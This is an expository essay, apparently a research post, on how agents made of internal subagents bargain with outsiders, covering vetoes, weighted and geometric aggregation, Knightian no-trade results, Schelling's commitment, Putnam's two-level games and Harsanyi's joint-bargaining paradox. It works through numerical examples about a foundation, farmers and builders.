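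These results depend on comparing the group with members that sample their actions from their own distributions. In the dinner example, a subagent that maximised its utility would always choose pizza, for a utility of about −0.105, and would do worse by joining the pool. The theorems therefore describe when agents that sample their actions can become more decisive together, but don't show that expected utility maximisers would want to form a coalition.

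Lee and colleagues also apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", a reported tendency for language models trained to show a helpful persona to become easier to push into a hostile one. If a helpful component gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, and the other helpful components don't lose weight, then components that pull the opposite way must gain weight too. They offer this as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such personas inside a trained model. A decomposition proves little by itself, because one of the paper's theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents.

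## Which outside deals an internal veto blocks

An outsider who bargains with a composite agent sees which offers it accepts, and the answers depend on how the agent combines its subagents. Suppose the charitable foundation already runs both a clinic and a library, and a builder wants some of its land. The builder makes two offers:

- Deal 1: the builder extends the clinic and takes the library's car park. Mara gains 5 and Jon loses 1.
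- Deal 2: the builder extends the library and takes the clinic's car park. Mara loses 1 and Jon gains 5.

The builder profits from both deals, and neither deal affects what the other is worth.

### The same offers under different rules

| How the foundation decides | Deal 1 alone | Deal 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either trustee can veto | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
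| Weighted sum, 0.9 for Mara and 0.1 for Jon | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Geometric rule, both trustees now at s | Accepts if s is above 1.25 | Accepts if s is above 1.25 | Accepts |
| A trustee drawn at random decides | Accepts half the time | Accepts half the time | Accepts |
| A gap means that either option will do | May accept | May accept | Accepts |

The veto committee refuses either deal on its own because one trustee would lose, but it accepts both together because each trustee then gains 4.

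A maximiser with equal weights gains 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 from either deal. With a weight of 0.9 on Mara, it would gain 4.4 from Deal 1 and lose 0.4 from Deal 2. It refuses Deal 2 whenever Mara's weight is above 5/6. In Critch's machine, a person's weight can pass this threshold as the machine learns. The machine would have accepted a deal that took 1 from Alice and gave Bob 5 after one rainy day, when Alice's weight was 0.75, but refused it after a second, when her weight was 0.9.

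Under Garrabrant's geometric rule, whether the foundation accepts a deal depends on how well off the trustees already are. If both start at s, Deal 1 changes the product of their utilities from s² to (s + 5)(s − 1), or s² + 4s − 5, which is larger only if s is above 1.25. At s = 2 the product rises from 4 to 7, but at s = 1.1 it falls from 1.21 to 0.61, because Jon would lose nearly everything he has. If Mara starts at 10 and Jon at 2, the foundation refuses Deal 1, which would lower the product from 20 to 15. It accepts Deal 2, which raises the product to 63.

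These figures assume that each trustee's zero lies below the status quo. If we set it at what the trustee has without the builder, as in the Nash bargaining solution, then s is 0. Either deal alone would then put one trustee below zero, so the foundation refuses each, as the veto committee does.

The last row describes agents like the one in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which may accept or refuse Deal 1. If the foundation knows that both offers are coming, though, it may stop after accepting one but can't refuse both, since accepting both is better for each trustee than accepting neither.

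The builder can therefore learn very little from a single refusal. A foundation that turns down Deal 2 might be a veto committee, a maximiser that favours Mara, a geometric agent in which Mara is already badly off, or an agent that could just as well have accepted it.

### Packages and internal payments

A builder who knows about the vetoes will offer the two deals as a package. The builder also needs to tie them together for a maximiser that favours Mara, which would accept the package, worth 4 to it, but would rather have Deal 1 alone.

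The trustees can also rescue Deal 1 themselves. If Mara compensates Jon with 2, she gains 3 and he gains 1. Any amount between 1 and 5 would work. Trustees can't properly give each other money, but Mara could let the library have more of next year's budget. Mara can give up almost 5 and Jon needs only 1, so both can still gain even if the transfer wastes nearly four fifths of what she gives up.

The two deals are harder to pass if they come from different builders, one after the other. Neither builder can offer the package, and once Deal 1 has gone through, Mara has no reason to let Deal 2 pass. Jon can foresee this, so he vetoes Deal 1. A deposit solves the problem. Suppose Mara sets aside 2 from her budget, which goes to Jon if she later vetoes Deal 2. She then gains 4 if she lets Deal 2 pass and 3 if she vetoes it, so she lets it pass. If the second builder never appears, Jon is still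 down by 1, so the trustees should write the deposit's terms to cover that case too.

Two trustees can arrange all this over lunch, but it's less clear what the parts of a single mind would use as a deposit.

### Concessions that change nothing

Bargainers normally expect a better offer to bring a deal closer, and with a maximiser it does. The foundation that gives Mara a weight of 0.9 is 0.4 short of accepting Deal 2. The builder can close the gap with a concession worth 0.45 to Mara or slightly more than 4 to Jon, because the foundation gives some weight to any benefit to either trustee.

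With vetoes, a concession matters only if it goes to the trustee who objects and is large enough to end the objection. The builder could add 50 to Mara's gain from Deal 1 and Jon would still block it. A concession worth 0.9 to Jon wouldn't change that, but one worth 1 would. Under the geometric rule with s = 1.1, the builder can get Deal 1 accepted by giving Mara alone a little over 6 more, even though Jon still loses.

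The economist Truman Bewley built a theory of choice on this kind of refusal in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986). Each person in the theory has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and prefers one gamble to another only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative. Such a person acts like a veto committee whose members all want the same thing but hold different beliefs.

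Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.3 and 0.6. She will buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for anything under 30 cents, and if she already has one, she will sell it for anything over 60 cents. Between those prices she does nothing. If a buyer offers her 35 cents for her ticket and then raises his bid to 55, she refuses both times. If she had a single probability of 0.45, she would sell at any price above 45 cents.

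Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Two people with single probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 can find a bet that both like. If their beliefs are ranges, they bet only when one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest, so someone with a range of 0.3 to 0.6 and someone with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 won't bet. He also mentioned experiments by Einhorn and Hogarth on insurance against events of vague probability, which tend to confirm that buyers bid less than sellers ask, though he acknowledged that this gap has several other explanations.

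Bewley noted that inertia doesn't follow from rationality, since it would be equally rational to move to an option one can't compare with the status quo. In the strictest version of his theory, inertia applies only to unexpected offers, because someone who foresees an offer can include it in their plans. For a committee of real members, we don't need to assume inertia separately, because the veto already keeps the committee at the status quo.

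### Two committees that fail to trade

The outsider may also be a committee, and then a veto on either side blocks the deal. In *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, Rigotti and Shannon (2005) studied a market of people with Bewley's preferences and gave conditions under which some assets go untraded.

For example, a hill farmer will harvest 6 tonnes of grain if the year is wet and 2 if it is dry, while a valley farmer will harvest 2 if it is wet and 6 if it is dry. Each values a harvest at the logarithm of its size, so an extra tonne is worth more in a bad year. They could insure each other by agreeing that the hill farmer gives the valley farmer grain in a wet year and gets grain back in a dry one.

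The table shows the rates at which each farmer would begin to trade, in tonnes of dry-year grain per tonne of wet-year grain. Both farmers have the same range of probabilities for a wet year.

| Probability of a wet year | Least the hill farmer will take | Most the valley farmer will give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

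The hill farmer sets her terms using her most optimistic belief about rain, which makes wet-year grain most valuable to her, and the valley farmer sets his using his most pessimistic one. Once their beliefs about the chance of rain range as widely as 0.25 to 0.75, no trade is acceptable under every belief on both sides, even though the farmers have identical preferences and very different harvests.

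In the last row, not trading is an equilibrium at any price between 0.75 and 1.33, and nothing determines which of these prices will prevail. Rigotti and Shannon showed that such indeterminacy in prices and in who gets what is robust and arises whatever the traders start with. They also found that equilibria change continuously, so a slight vagueness in the farmers' beliefs moves the outcome only slightly, as the table's second row suggests.

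Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, extended these results to markets that last many periods. They showed that we can find the equilibria by picking one probability from each trader's range and solving the resulting ordinary market. Every choice gives an equilibrium, so widening the ranges can add equilibria but never remove them. If we pick 0.5 for both farmers, for example, each ends up with 4 tonnes whatever the weather.

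The hill farmer's probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.8, so she can't rank this result against her own harvest. At a probability of 0.8, she would rather have kept her 6 and 2 tonnes. Inertia rules out such equilibria. Rigotti and Shannon proved, according to Dana and Riedel, that if not trading is an equilibrium, it is the only one that satisfies inertia. But in an example where people's ranges were narrow enough for trade, Dana and Riedel found infinitely many equilibria that satisfy inertia.

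The failure to trade can also be selective. In one example, traders fully insure each other against risks with known probabilities, and full insurance against risks with vague probabilities remains an equilibrium as long as the vagueness is small. Above a threshold of vagueness, there is an equilibrium in which they still insure all the known risks but none of the vague ones. An outsider who sees a committee make other deals could conclude that it is willing to bargain, and then find that it refuses any deal on the one subject where its members' beliefs diverge.

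### The default decides between unranked settlements

Suppose the foundation again has neither project, and a builder can put up either the clinic, worth (3, 1) to Mara and Jon, or the library, worth (1, 3). If an earlier agreement reserves the site for one of these projects unless both trustees decide otherwise, the foundation gets that project.

The default also protects whoever already has the contract from competitors. A rival who offers a clinic in place of the library must add the bonus of 2 that Jon needs to consent. If the foundation used equal weights or the geometric rule, the two projects would tie, and a rival could win with the smallest improvement.

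In Bewley's theory, two people with the same preferences can choose different options from the same set, and each can refuse to switch to the other's. Bewley thought this might help explain why wages are so rigid. Workers and owners may agree on what is fair but have no clear idea of what the firm can afford, and each side can exaggerate its opinion. This vagueness raises bargaining costs. The two sides can save trouble by adjusting the last wage for productivity and the cost of living, which makes the old agreement the default for the new one.

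Some gains from trade can return if the agent chose its default arbitrarily. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, pointed out that each person's endowment is fixed in the no-trade results. In their model, people choose their endowments from a range of possibilities before anyone can trade, for example by deciding how much to spend on irrigation. Two people with the same preferences and possibilities may choose differently and later gain by trading.

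Suppose two farmers have identical land, and each can choose any plan that yields w tonnes in a wet year and d tonnes in a dry one, as long as w² + d² is at most 100. One chooses w = 8 and d = 6, the other chooses w = 6 and d = 8, and neither ranks the two plans. Together they harvest 14 tonnes in either kind of year. If each switched to a plan that yields about 7.07 tonnes in both, they would harvest about 14.14. They could divide this so that each gets about 0.07 tonnes more than before in either kind of year, and no member of either farmer's committee would object. This gain isn't available when the farmers can't change what they grow.

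### The order of offers

If the foundation has no default project, the order of the builder's offers can determine which project it chooses. The first offer moves the foundation from (0, 0) to (3, 1) or (1, 3), and one trustee then vetoes a switch to the other project, just as the pizza committee keeps its first topping. A builder who earns more from libraries can therefore get the library chosen by offering it first.

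This works because the trustees judge each offer against what they have now. Suppose instead that they know the builder will offer the library first and the clinic second. If the first offer fails, Jon will accept the clinic, since it gives him 1 instead of nothing. Mara therefore vetoes the library, so the last offer now wins and she gets 3 from the clinic instead of 1 from the library.

If the second offer arrives with probability q, Mara expects 3q by waiting and gets 1 by accepting the library, so she waits when q is above 1/3. A builder who wants to build the library should therefore make it the only offer, or persuade Mara that a clinic is unlikely to follow. If she waits and no clinic follows, the foundation gets nothing, even though both trustees preferred the library to nothing.

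A maximiser with unequal weights would end up with the same project in either order, as long as it can switch. With equal weights, the order can matter only as a tie-breaker.

Bewley's version of inertia gives a similar result for a series of surprise offers. Each option that the person accepts becomes the new status quo, which later offers have to beat. To test this, he proposed showing subjects a photograph of a stranger and offering them a series of gambles on the stranger's age, each as an alternative to the last one they accepted. If the looser version of inertia is right, a single set of probabilities should make every gamble they accept at least as good as the one before. The strict version doesn't predict this, because the subjects would soon expect further offers.

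### Why so many settlements are stable

The default and the order of offers have so much influence because a veto committee can stop at many different settlements. Mandler (2008), in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics*, found that when people's preferences are incomplete, the Pareto optimal allocations can have the same dimension as the set of all allocations, so they may fill an area where we'd normally expect a line.

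In the farmers' example, the two have 8 tonnes of wet-year grain and 8 tonnes of dry-year grain between them. If both put the chance of a wet year at exactly 0.5, an allocation is Pareto optimal only if each farmer has as much wet-year grain as dry-year grain. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, their original harvests and the allocations nearby are optimal too. For example, after the hill farmer gives the valley farmer a quarter of a tonne of wet-year grain, she asks for at least 1.39 tonnes of dry-year grain per further tonne and he offers at most 0.67, so they still can't agree on a trade.

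Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, treats a person who chooses inconsistently as a set of agents, one for each frame of mind or date, and counts one option as better for that person only if all the agents agree. At an optimum, each person's refusals are then compatible with an interval of prices. If one price lies strictly inside everyone's interval and the intervals shift gradually as the allocation changes, they still overlap after a small reallocation, so every allocation close enough to the optimum is also optimal. A small distortion, such as a little pollution, therefore gives no reason for a change that every agent within every person accepts.

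The same thing happens when the parties act independently, without a contract. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, studied games in which a player may have several goals. In a Nash equilibrium, no player prefers to change their choice alone. She showed that the equilibria of such a game are exactly the equilibria of all the ordinary games produced by completing every player's preferences. If each player's goals are concave functions, completing the preferences with weighted sums of those goals is enough to find every equilibrium.

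Bade's own examples are firms that want both profits and sales. Suppose two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both care only about profit, each produces 4. Now suppose one of them is a veto committee, with one manager who wants profit and another who wants to sell as many units as possible. An output of 5 is stable for this firm if its rival produces 3.5, which is the rival's best reply:

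- If it raises its output to 5.1, its profit falls from 17.5 to 17.34, so the profit manager objects.
- If it lowers its output to 4.9, its profit rises to 17.64, but the sales manager objects.

The same output results if the firm maximises its profit plus 1.5 times its sales. Other weights give other equilibria, with outputs from 4 to nearly 12. The rival can't work out from the managers' goals which equilibrium to expect. In *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade observes that there are many equilibria because it is hard to find moves that a player definitely prefers. She found that adding stricter conditions, a common way to narrow down a set of equilibria, was less promising here than one might hope.

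Weighted sums can miss some stable settlements when the options are few and separate. Suppose the foundation has a settlement worth (1, 1) to its two trustees, and the only alternatives are worth (3, 0) and (0, 3). The settlement is stable because each alternative leaves one trustee worse off, and that trustee vetoes it. But with any weights that sum to 1, the settlement scores 1 and the better alternative scores at least 1.5. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) explains why. Under the conditions it sets out, the equilibria found with weighted sums are those in which no random mixture of a player's actions is better than the action taken. Here, a fair coin toss between the two alternatives is worth 1.5 to each trustee. An outsider who has had both alternatives vetoed can therefore offer the toss, provided that both trustees trust it and will honour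 the result.

### Waste and protection

The trustees' units are arbitrary, so we can't subtract Jon's loss from Mara's gain to work out what the foundation loses when Jon vetoes Deal 1. With the current figures, Mara would gain 5 and Jon would lose 1, so the veto seems to waste 4 units. If we multiply Jon's figures by ten, he would lose 10, and the veto seems to save 5 units instead.

A better test is whether everyone, including the outsider, would have preferred some achievable outcome to the refusal. If Deal 1 is the only deal on offer and Mara can't compensate Jon, there is no such outcome, and the veto has protected Jon from a loss. If the builder would also have agreed to the package, or if the trustees could have arranged a payment, the refusal wasted a gain. A veto that protects Jon now may therefore become wasteful once a second builder arrives.

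Judged this way, the farmers' failure to trade isn't wasteful. According to *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, all of Rigotti and Shannon's equilibria are Pareto efficient, but this result covers only a market that opens once and where people can trade claims on every possible event. The farmers may also be too pessimistic about each other's offers because they lack information. If weather records narrowed their range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.4–0.6, they'd be able to trade. An outsider who faces a veto based on beliefs may do better to pay for a survey than to raise the offer.

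Some refusals are sensible when they occur but result from earlier bad planning. Bewley gives the example of a borrower whose future income will be 3 or 5, and who puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. Ignoring the possibility of insurance, she reasonably plans to borrow 2. An insurer then offers her two units of money if her income is low in return for one unit if it is high. She refuses, because the offer would leave her worse off on average if the chance of a low income is only 1/6. Had she considered borrowing and insurance together, she could have planned to borrow slightly more and to buy a little insurance if anyone offered it. That plan has a higher expected value at every probability in her range.

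An efficient settlement can survive even when every member has a veto. *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (Bade and Segal-Halevi, 2018) studies families whose members share whatever the family receives, and gives countries dividing disputed land, water or oil as another application. If the default is an equal division of divisible goods among the families, then under mild conditions some Pareto optimal division leaves every member of every family at least as well off, so nobody has a reason to veto it. The paper finds one by scaling each person's utility so that an equal share is worth 1, then raising the lowest utility as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

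The result changes if people also veto any division in which they'd rather have another family's share. Bade and Segal-Halevi prove that an efficient division without such envy still exists for two families, but it may not for three or more. They describe three families who can spend money on charity or modern art. One family cares only about charity, another only about art, and the third has members of both kinds. If the first two families spend $100 each, the third needs $200, because its charity lover will envy any family that gives more to charity, and its art lover will envy any family that buys more art. With equal budgets, someone in the third family would therefore envy another family.

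An outside planner can sometimes choose when the committees can't. In Mandler's proposal, the planner compares how much different people gain from each kind of good, but doesn't complete any person's preferences. A planner who weighs the two farmers equally would split both the wet-year and the dry-year grain evenly, whatever the chance of rain, giving each farmer 4 tonnes every year. But with the widest range of beliefs, both farmers would refuse this plan, so the planner would need the power to impose it.

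The value of the vetoes to the foundation depends on which deals outsiders tend to offer. Suppose builders keep offering deals like Deal 1 and Deal 2, and a fraction f of them favour Mara. If the trustees accept them all, Jon gains 5 − 6f per deal on average, and Mara gains 6f − 1. Both gain on average if f is between 1/6 and 5/6, so vetoing the deals one by one leaves both worse off than accepting them all. Above 5/6, Jon is better off with his veto.

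But builders may change their offers once they learn that the vetoes are gone. A foundation that simply adds up the trustees' utilities will accept a deal worth +5 to Mara and −4.9 to Jon. If the library's land is worth more to builders than the clinic's, they can keep making such offers until Jon has little left to lose.

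## Whether internal vetoes win better terms or lose the deal

Builders who know that a foundation will accept almost anything can offer it very little. So a veto that blocks bad deals may also lead builders to make better offers. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known argument that negotiators can gain from being unable to give way. The political scientist Robert Putnam added that the same inability makes talks more likely to fail.

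### The power to bind oneself

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considered negotiations in which both sides would prefer any of a range of deals to no deal. Each side would give way rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so nothing in the situation determines which deal they reach. The advantage goes to a side that can no longer give way and can show it.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

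The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't undo it. Schelling pointed out that the seller could find the other party to the bet and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer. They would have a reason to accept, since they would get nothing from a sale at $16,000.

A committee can bind a negotiator without a bet. Schelling described an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months. He also described union officials who persuade their members to expect a wage of $2 when management is likely to offer $1.60, so that the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less. Mara's and Jon's vetoes bind anyone who negotiates for the foundation in the same way. But a builder can often reach the trustee who objects, just as the seller can look for the other party to the bet. If it is cheaper to compensate Jon separately than to improve the whole offer,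 Mara gains little from his veto.

Binding oneself can also lose the deal. If two people each post a letter committing them to their own price before receiving the other's letter, neither can accept the other's price and there is no sale. Schelling thought all his examples carried this risk of stalemate.

### Win-sets and ratification

Putnam (1988) described international talks as a two-level game, in which negotiators reach a tentative agreement that each side must then ratify at home. He called the agreements that a side would ratify its win-set. Ratification need not involve a vote. Labour unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated have in effect failed to ratify it. A veto committee's win-set contains the deals that no member objects to.

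Suppose a builder can pay at most 100 for a foundation's land, and the trustees will ratify any price of at least 40. If a new trustee with a veto insists on at least 70, the possible prices shrink from 40–100 to 70–100, and the foundation can expect to get more. If the new trustee insists on at least 110, no price is acceptable to both sides, and there is no deal.

Putnam found both effects in practice. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Before the Falklands war, by contrast, Britain and Argentina each rejected tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and war became almost inevitable once it was clear that their win-sets did not overlap.

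A negotiator with a small win-set also has trouble making believable promises. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, where someone breaks a promise because they gain by it, from involuntary defection, where they can't get their own side to ratify what they promised. At the Bonn summit in 1978, the Americans had to convince their partners both that domestic politics limited what President Carter could promise on energy and that he could deliver what he promised. A foundation that points to Jon's veto to get a better price has the same problem, because the more the builder believes in the veto, the more it will doubt that the trustees will approve the final contract.

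In a model where ratifiers act strategically, Humphreys found that ratification requirements consistently help negotiators, even in settings where earlier models showed no effect. Negotiators benefit when their own side is united on issues where the two negotiators agree and divided on issues where the negotiators disagree.

### A model of the trade-off

We can see both the better terms and the higher risk in a small model of our own. An outsider makes one offer, x, between 0 and 1, which every member of the committee receives. The outsider keeps 1 − x. Each member accepts if x is at least their private threshold. The thresholds are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If there is no deal, everyone gets nothing.

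A single member accepts with probability x, so the outsider chooses x to maximise x(1 − x). If three members must all accept, the outsider maximises x³(1 − x). If two of the three are enough, the chance of acceptance is 3x² − 2x³, so the outsider maximises (3x² − 2x³)(1 − x). A member's gain from a deal is x minus their threshold, so the gain can be negative for a member who is outvoted.

| Who must accept | Best offer | Chance of a deal | Outsider's average gain | Each member's average gain |
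|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Two of three | 0.58 | 62% | 0.26 | 0.108 |
| All three | 0.75 | 42% | 0.105 | 0.158 |

Unanimity raises the offer by half but makes a deal less likely. The members still do better on average, and the outsider bears most of the loss. Majority rule makes a deal more likely than with a single member, but the members gain less because some of them must accept a deal they didn't want.

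The advantage of unanimity depends on how much the outsider has to give. If the outsider keeps 0.6 − x instead of 1 − x, it offers a single member 0.3, and the member accepts 30 per cent of the time. It offers three members with vetoes 0.45, and all three accept only 9 per cent of the time. Each member's average gain is then about 0.02, compared with 0.045 for the single member. In this model, unanimity benefits the members only if the outsider has more than about 0.89 to give.

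The failures also depend on secrecy. Putnam noted that negotiators who knew the win-sets exactly would never propose an agreement that somebody would reject. If the outsider in the original model could see every threshold, it would offer the highest one and always reach a deal. With three members holding vetoes, the offer would average 0.75, and each member would gain 0.25 on average. A single member would gain nothing, because the offer would equal that member's threshold. If the outsider had only 0.6 to give, however, it would still fail whenever at least one of the three thresholds was above 0.6, which would happen 78 per cent of the time.

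### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

In 1977, John Harsanyi pointed out that people can do worse by bargaining together than by bargaining alone. Suppose three people can share a dollar if they all agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 1/3. If two of them bargain as one party, that party gets 1/2, which leaves each of the two with 1/4.

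The loss grows with the size of the group. If nine people bargain separately with an outsider, each of the ten gets 1/10. If the nine act as one party, the outsider gets half, and each of the nine gets 1/18.

Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, studied a rule that produces this result. It maximises the product of everyone's gains, each raised to the power 1/c, where c is the size of that person's group. In the example, the exponents are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. A rule of this form divides a fixed sum in proportion to the exponents, so the three people get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

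Five conditions single out this rule, and the ordinary Nash solution satisfies four of them. It fails the one requiring that every group get the same total when the parties divide a dollar, whatever the group's size. The paradox therefore comes from counting each group once. Bergantiños and colleagues also showed that five rules for a wider class of games all give the same answer in bargaining problems.

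They thought the paradox matters less when people can't leave their group, as when countries made up of local governments bargain over greenhouse gas emissions. Subagents in a single mind usually can't leave either. The paradox may not bear on whether they should join, but it still affects whether they should bargain as a single party.

### When joining pays

Chae and Heidhues (2001) had proposed the same rule in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, which they published in 2004 as *A Group Bargaining Solution*. They treated a group as an institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They found that forming a group is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everyone agrees, but can be profitable in other situations.

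Chae and Heidhues's *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining* considers two separate local markets. In each, a cable television operator bargains with a broadcaster over the right to carry the broadcaster's programmes. Neither deal depends on the other, so it isn't obvious why the two operators would gain by merging.

Suppose each market has a profit of 1 to divide, both operators value money at its square root, and the broadcasters want as much money as possible. Under the Nash solution, an operator that bargains alone gets 1/3, because it is more afraid of losing the deal than the broadcaster is. If the operators instead pool their income and share it equally, each still has half of the operators' income from the other market when talks with one broadcaster fail. They are therefore less afraid of failure and get about 0.46 in each market.

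Chae and Heidhues called this the fall-back position effect. They also identified a risk-sharing effect, in which two members who share the loss from a breakdown are each more willing to risk one. Both effects depend on the members' attitudes to risk. In the example, operators that valued money in proportion to its amount would get 1/2 whether they merged or not.

Chae and Heidhues couldn't put the merged operator's utility into the Nash product, because a group's behaviour may not fit any utility function. The foundation had the same difficulty when it bargained with a builder. They started from an older idea of Frederik Zeuthen's. When two parties insist on different terms, each has a highest probability of breakdown it would accept rather than concede, and the party with the lower probability has to concede something. When each party is an individual, this leads to the Nash solution. Chae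 and Heidhues extended the idea to groups by asking how much the members would give up to avoid a small risk of breakdown.

People can also gain by bargaining as one party when they have a shared alternative to the deal. Suppose two of the three people dividing a dollar could get 60 cents together without the third, although neither could get anything alone. If they bargain as one party with 60 cents as their disagreement point, they get 80 cents, or 40 cents each, which is more than the 1/3 of a dollar each would get by bargaining separately.

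It is less clear whether they need to join to benefit from this threat. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends the Nash solution to cases where groups as well as individuals can walk away. The extended solution still subtracts what each individual would get alone, but treats what a group could get as a limit on the possible deals. In the example, an equal division already gives the two people about 67 cents together, so their 60-cent threat changes nothing. If they could get 80 cents without the third person, they would receive 40 cents each and leave the third with 20.

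### How much a group should count

We can avoid the paradox by giving larger groups more weight. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) found a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α is a nonnegative constant. Their conditions don't determine α. When a pair bargains with one outsider over a dollar, the results are as follows.

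| α | Weight of the pair | Each member of the pair | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

At α = 0 the group counts as one bargainer, and the paradox appears in full. Joining makes no difference at α = 1 and is an advantage above 1.

According to *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005), Chae and Heidhues attributed the paradox to the loss of a "right to talk". When two people join together, they have one such right instead of two, which helps the outsider. Vidal-Puga made the idea precise by treating the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal.

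The mechanism first picks a proposer at random within each group, and the other members accept or reject the proposal. It then picks one group's proposal at random to put to the other groups. If anyone rejects a proposal, the talks either start again or continue without the proposer, or without the whole proposing group if the rejection came from outside. In an earlier version, every group's proposal was equally likely to be picked. Vidal-Puga made the chance proportional to the group's size, so that a member who joins keeps the same chance to propose. In the dollar example, this restores 1/3 each.

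Another example shows how the right to talk interacts with a group's alternatives. Two players can each get 1 alone, and a third can get about 2.69. All three can get about 5.19 together. The first two can get 2.5 as a pair with full information, but only 2 if they have private information. The table shows what each of them expects from the negotiation.

| | Bargain separately | Join, with equal chances for each group | Join, with chances by size |
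|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| Private information | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

With private information, the pair can get no more together than its members could get alone. Joining then hurts them if each group has an equal chance to propose, but helps if larger groups propose more often. The published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012), reports that the paradox disappears in convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

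Because Vidal-Puga's formula counts the people on each side, a bargainer can, oddly, gain by bringing along someone who contributes nothing. Suppose two people can share a dollar, and each would get 1/2. If the second brings along a third who contributes nothing, the first person's share falls to 1/3, while the second gets 7/12 and the third gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defended this kind of result by arguing that someone who adds nothing to the total may still have bargaining power.

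The number of subagents is a poor guide to a single mind's bargaining power, because an outsider can't tell from its preferences how many subagents it has. Giving weight to each subagent it reports would encourage it to report more.

### Raising the ratification threshold

The number of members matters less if the outsider needs only some of them to agree. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) studied two groups that bargain over a fixed surplus and may differ in size and in the supermajority each needs to ratify a deal. They found that a group's total share increases with the supermajority it needs but doesn't depend on its size.

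The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* gives the example of a treaty between the United States and Mexico that needs the approval of at least 64 of 96 senators. This requirement limits Mexico's ability to play the states off against one another. Under a simple majority, Mexico could offer concessions to 49 senators and nothing to the others.

A higher threshold also makes the division within the group more equal, while a larger group divides its share less equally. Delegating the negotiation to a small committee weakens the group. When only some members can influence proposals, the others accept less, so the group's total falls and inequality rises. Schelling's agent, by contrast, gained from instructions that nobody could change.

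In an earlier version of the paper, Sethi and Yoo found that smaller groups get more, which would give dictatorships an innate advantage over democracies, although democracies could offset some of it with supermajority rules. The published version has no such size effect. But if a group's total doesn't depend on its size, each member of a larger group still gets less on average.

These results are about dividing a surplus whose size everyone can take as given. They don't imply that a high threshold has no downside when, as in our model, the outsider has to guess what each member will accept.

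### Groups that test the outsider

In our model, the committee waited for an offer and had private information. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, Anesi and Buisseret (2023) studied the reverse case, in which the group makes offers to an outsider whose cost of agreeing is private. The members' benefits from a deal are public but change from one period to the next. They found that members favour more aggressive offers in a group than they would if they were negotiating alone, unless they expect to control every later offer.

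Suppose the foundation rents a hall each year for two years. The owner's cost of letting it is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and only the owner knows which. Mara's benefit from the hall this year is 2.95, and next year each trustee's benefit is equally likely to be anything between 2.2 and 3.8. The trustees count next year's gains at half their value.

An offer of 2 is certain to succeed, so it reveals nothing about the owner's cost. An offer of 1.5 succeeds only if the cost is 1, so the owner's response reveals the cost. An offer of 1 wouldn't work, because an owner with a cost of 1 could refuse it, pass for one with a cost of 2, and get 2 next year. Mara's expected gain over the two years depends on who will decide next year.

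| Who decides next year | Offer 2 now | Offer 1.5 now |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1.500 | 1.475 |
| Jon | 1.450 | 1.475 |

If the trustees know the owner's cost next year, they will both want to offer exactly that amount, so it doesn't matter who decides. If they don't know it, Jon may offer 1 when Mara badly wants the hall, or 2 when she would rather gamble. Mara takes the riskier offer now to avoid that disagreement later. The effect occurs only if it is uncertain whose wishes will prevail. In the two-period version, it disappears for members of the deciding majority if everyone's benefits stay the same.

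More aggressive offers fail more often, which can lead a group to give up its own voting rules. In another example, five members decide by majority vote. Two have little to gain from a deal and want to gamble on a low offer, while two badly want a deal now. The fifth is in between and would also gamble, but only because she may lose later votes. The two who want a deal can vote with her to give her sole control, and she then makes a generous offer.

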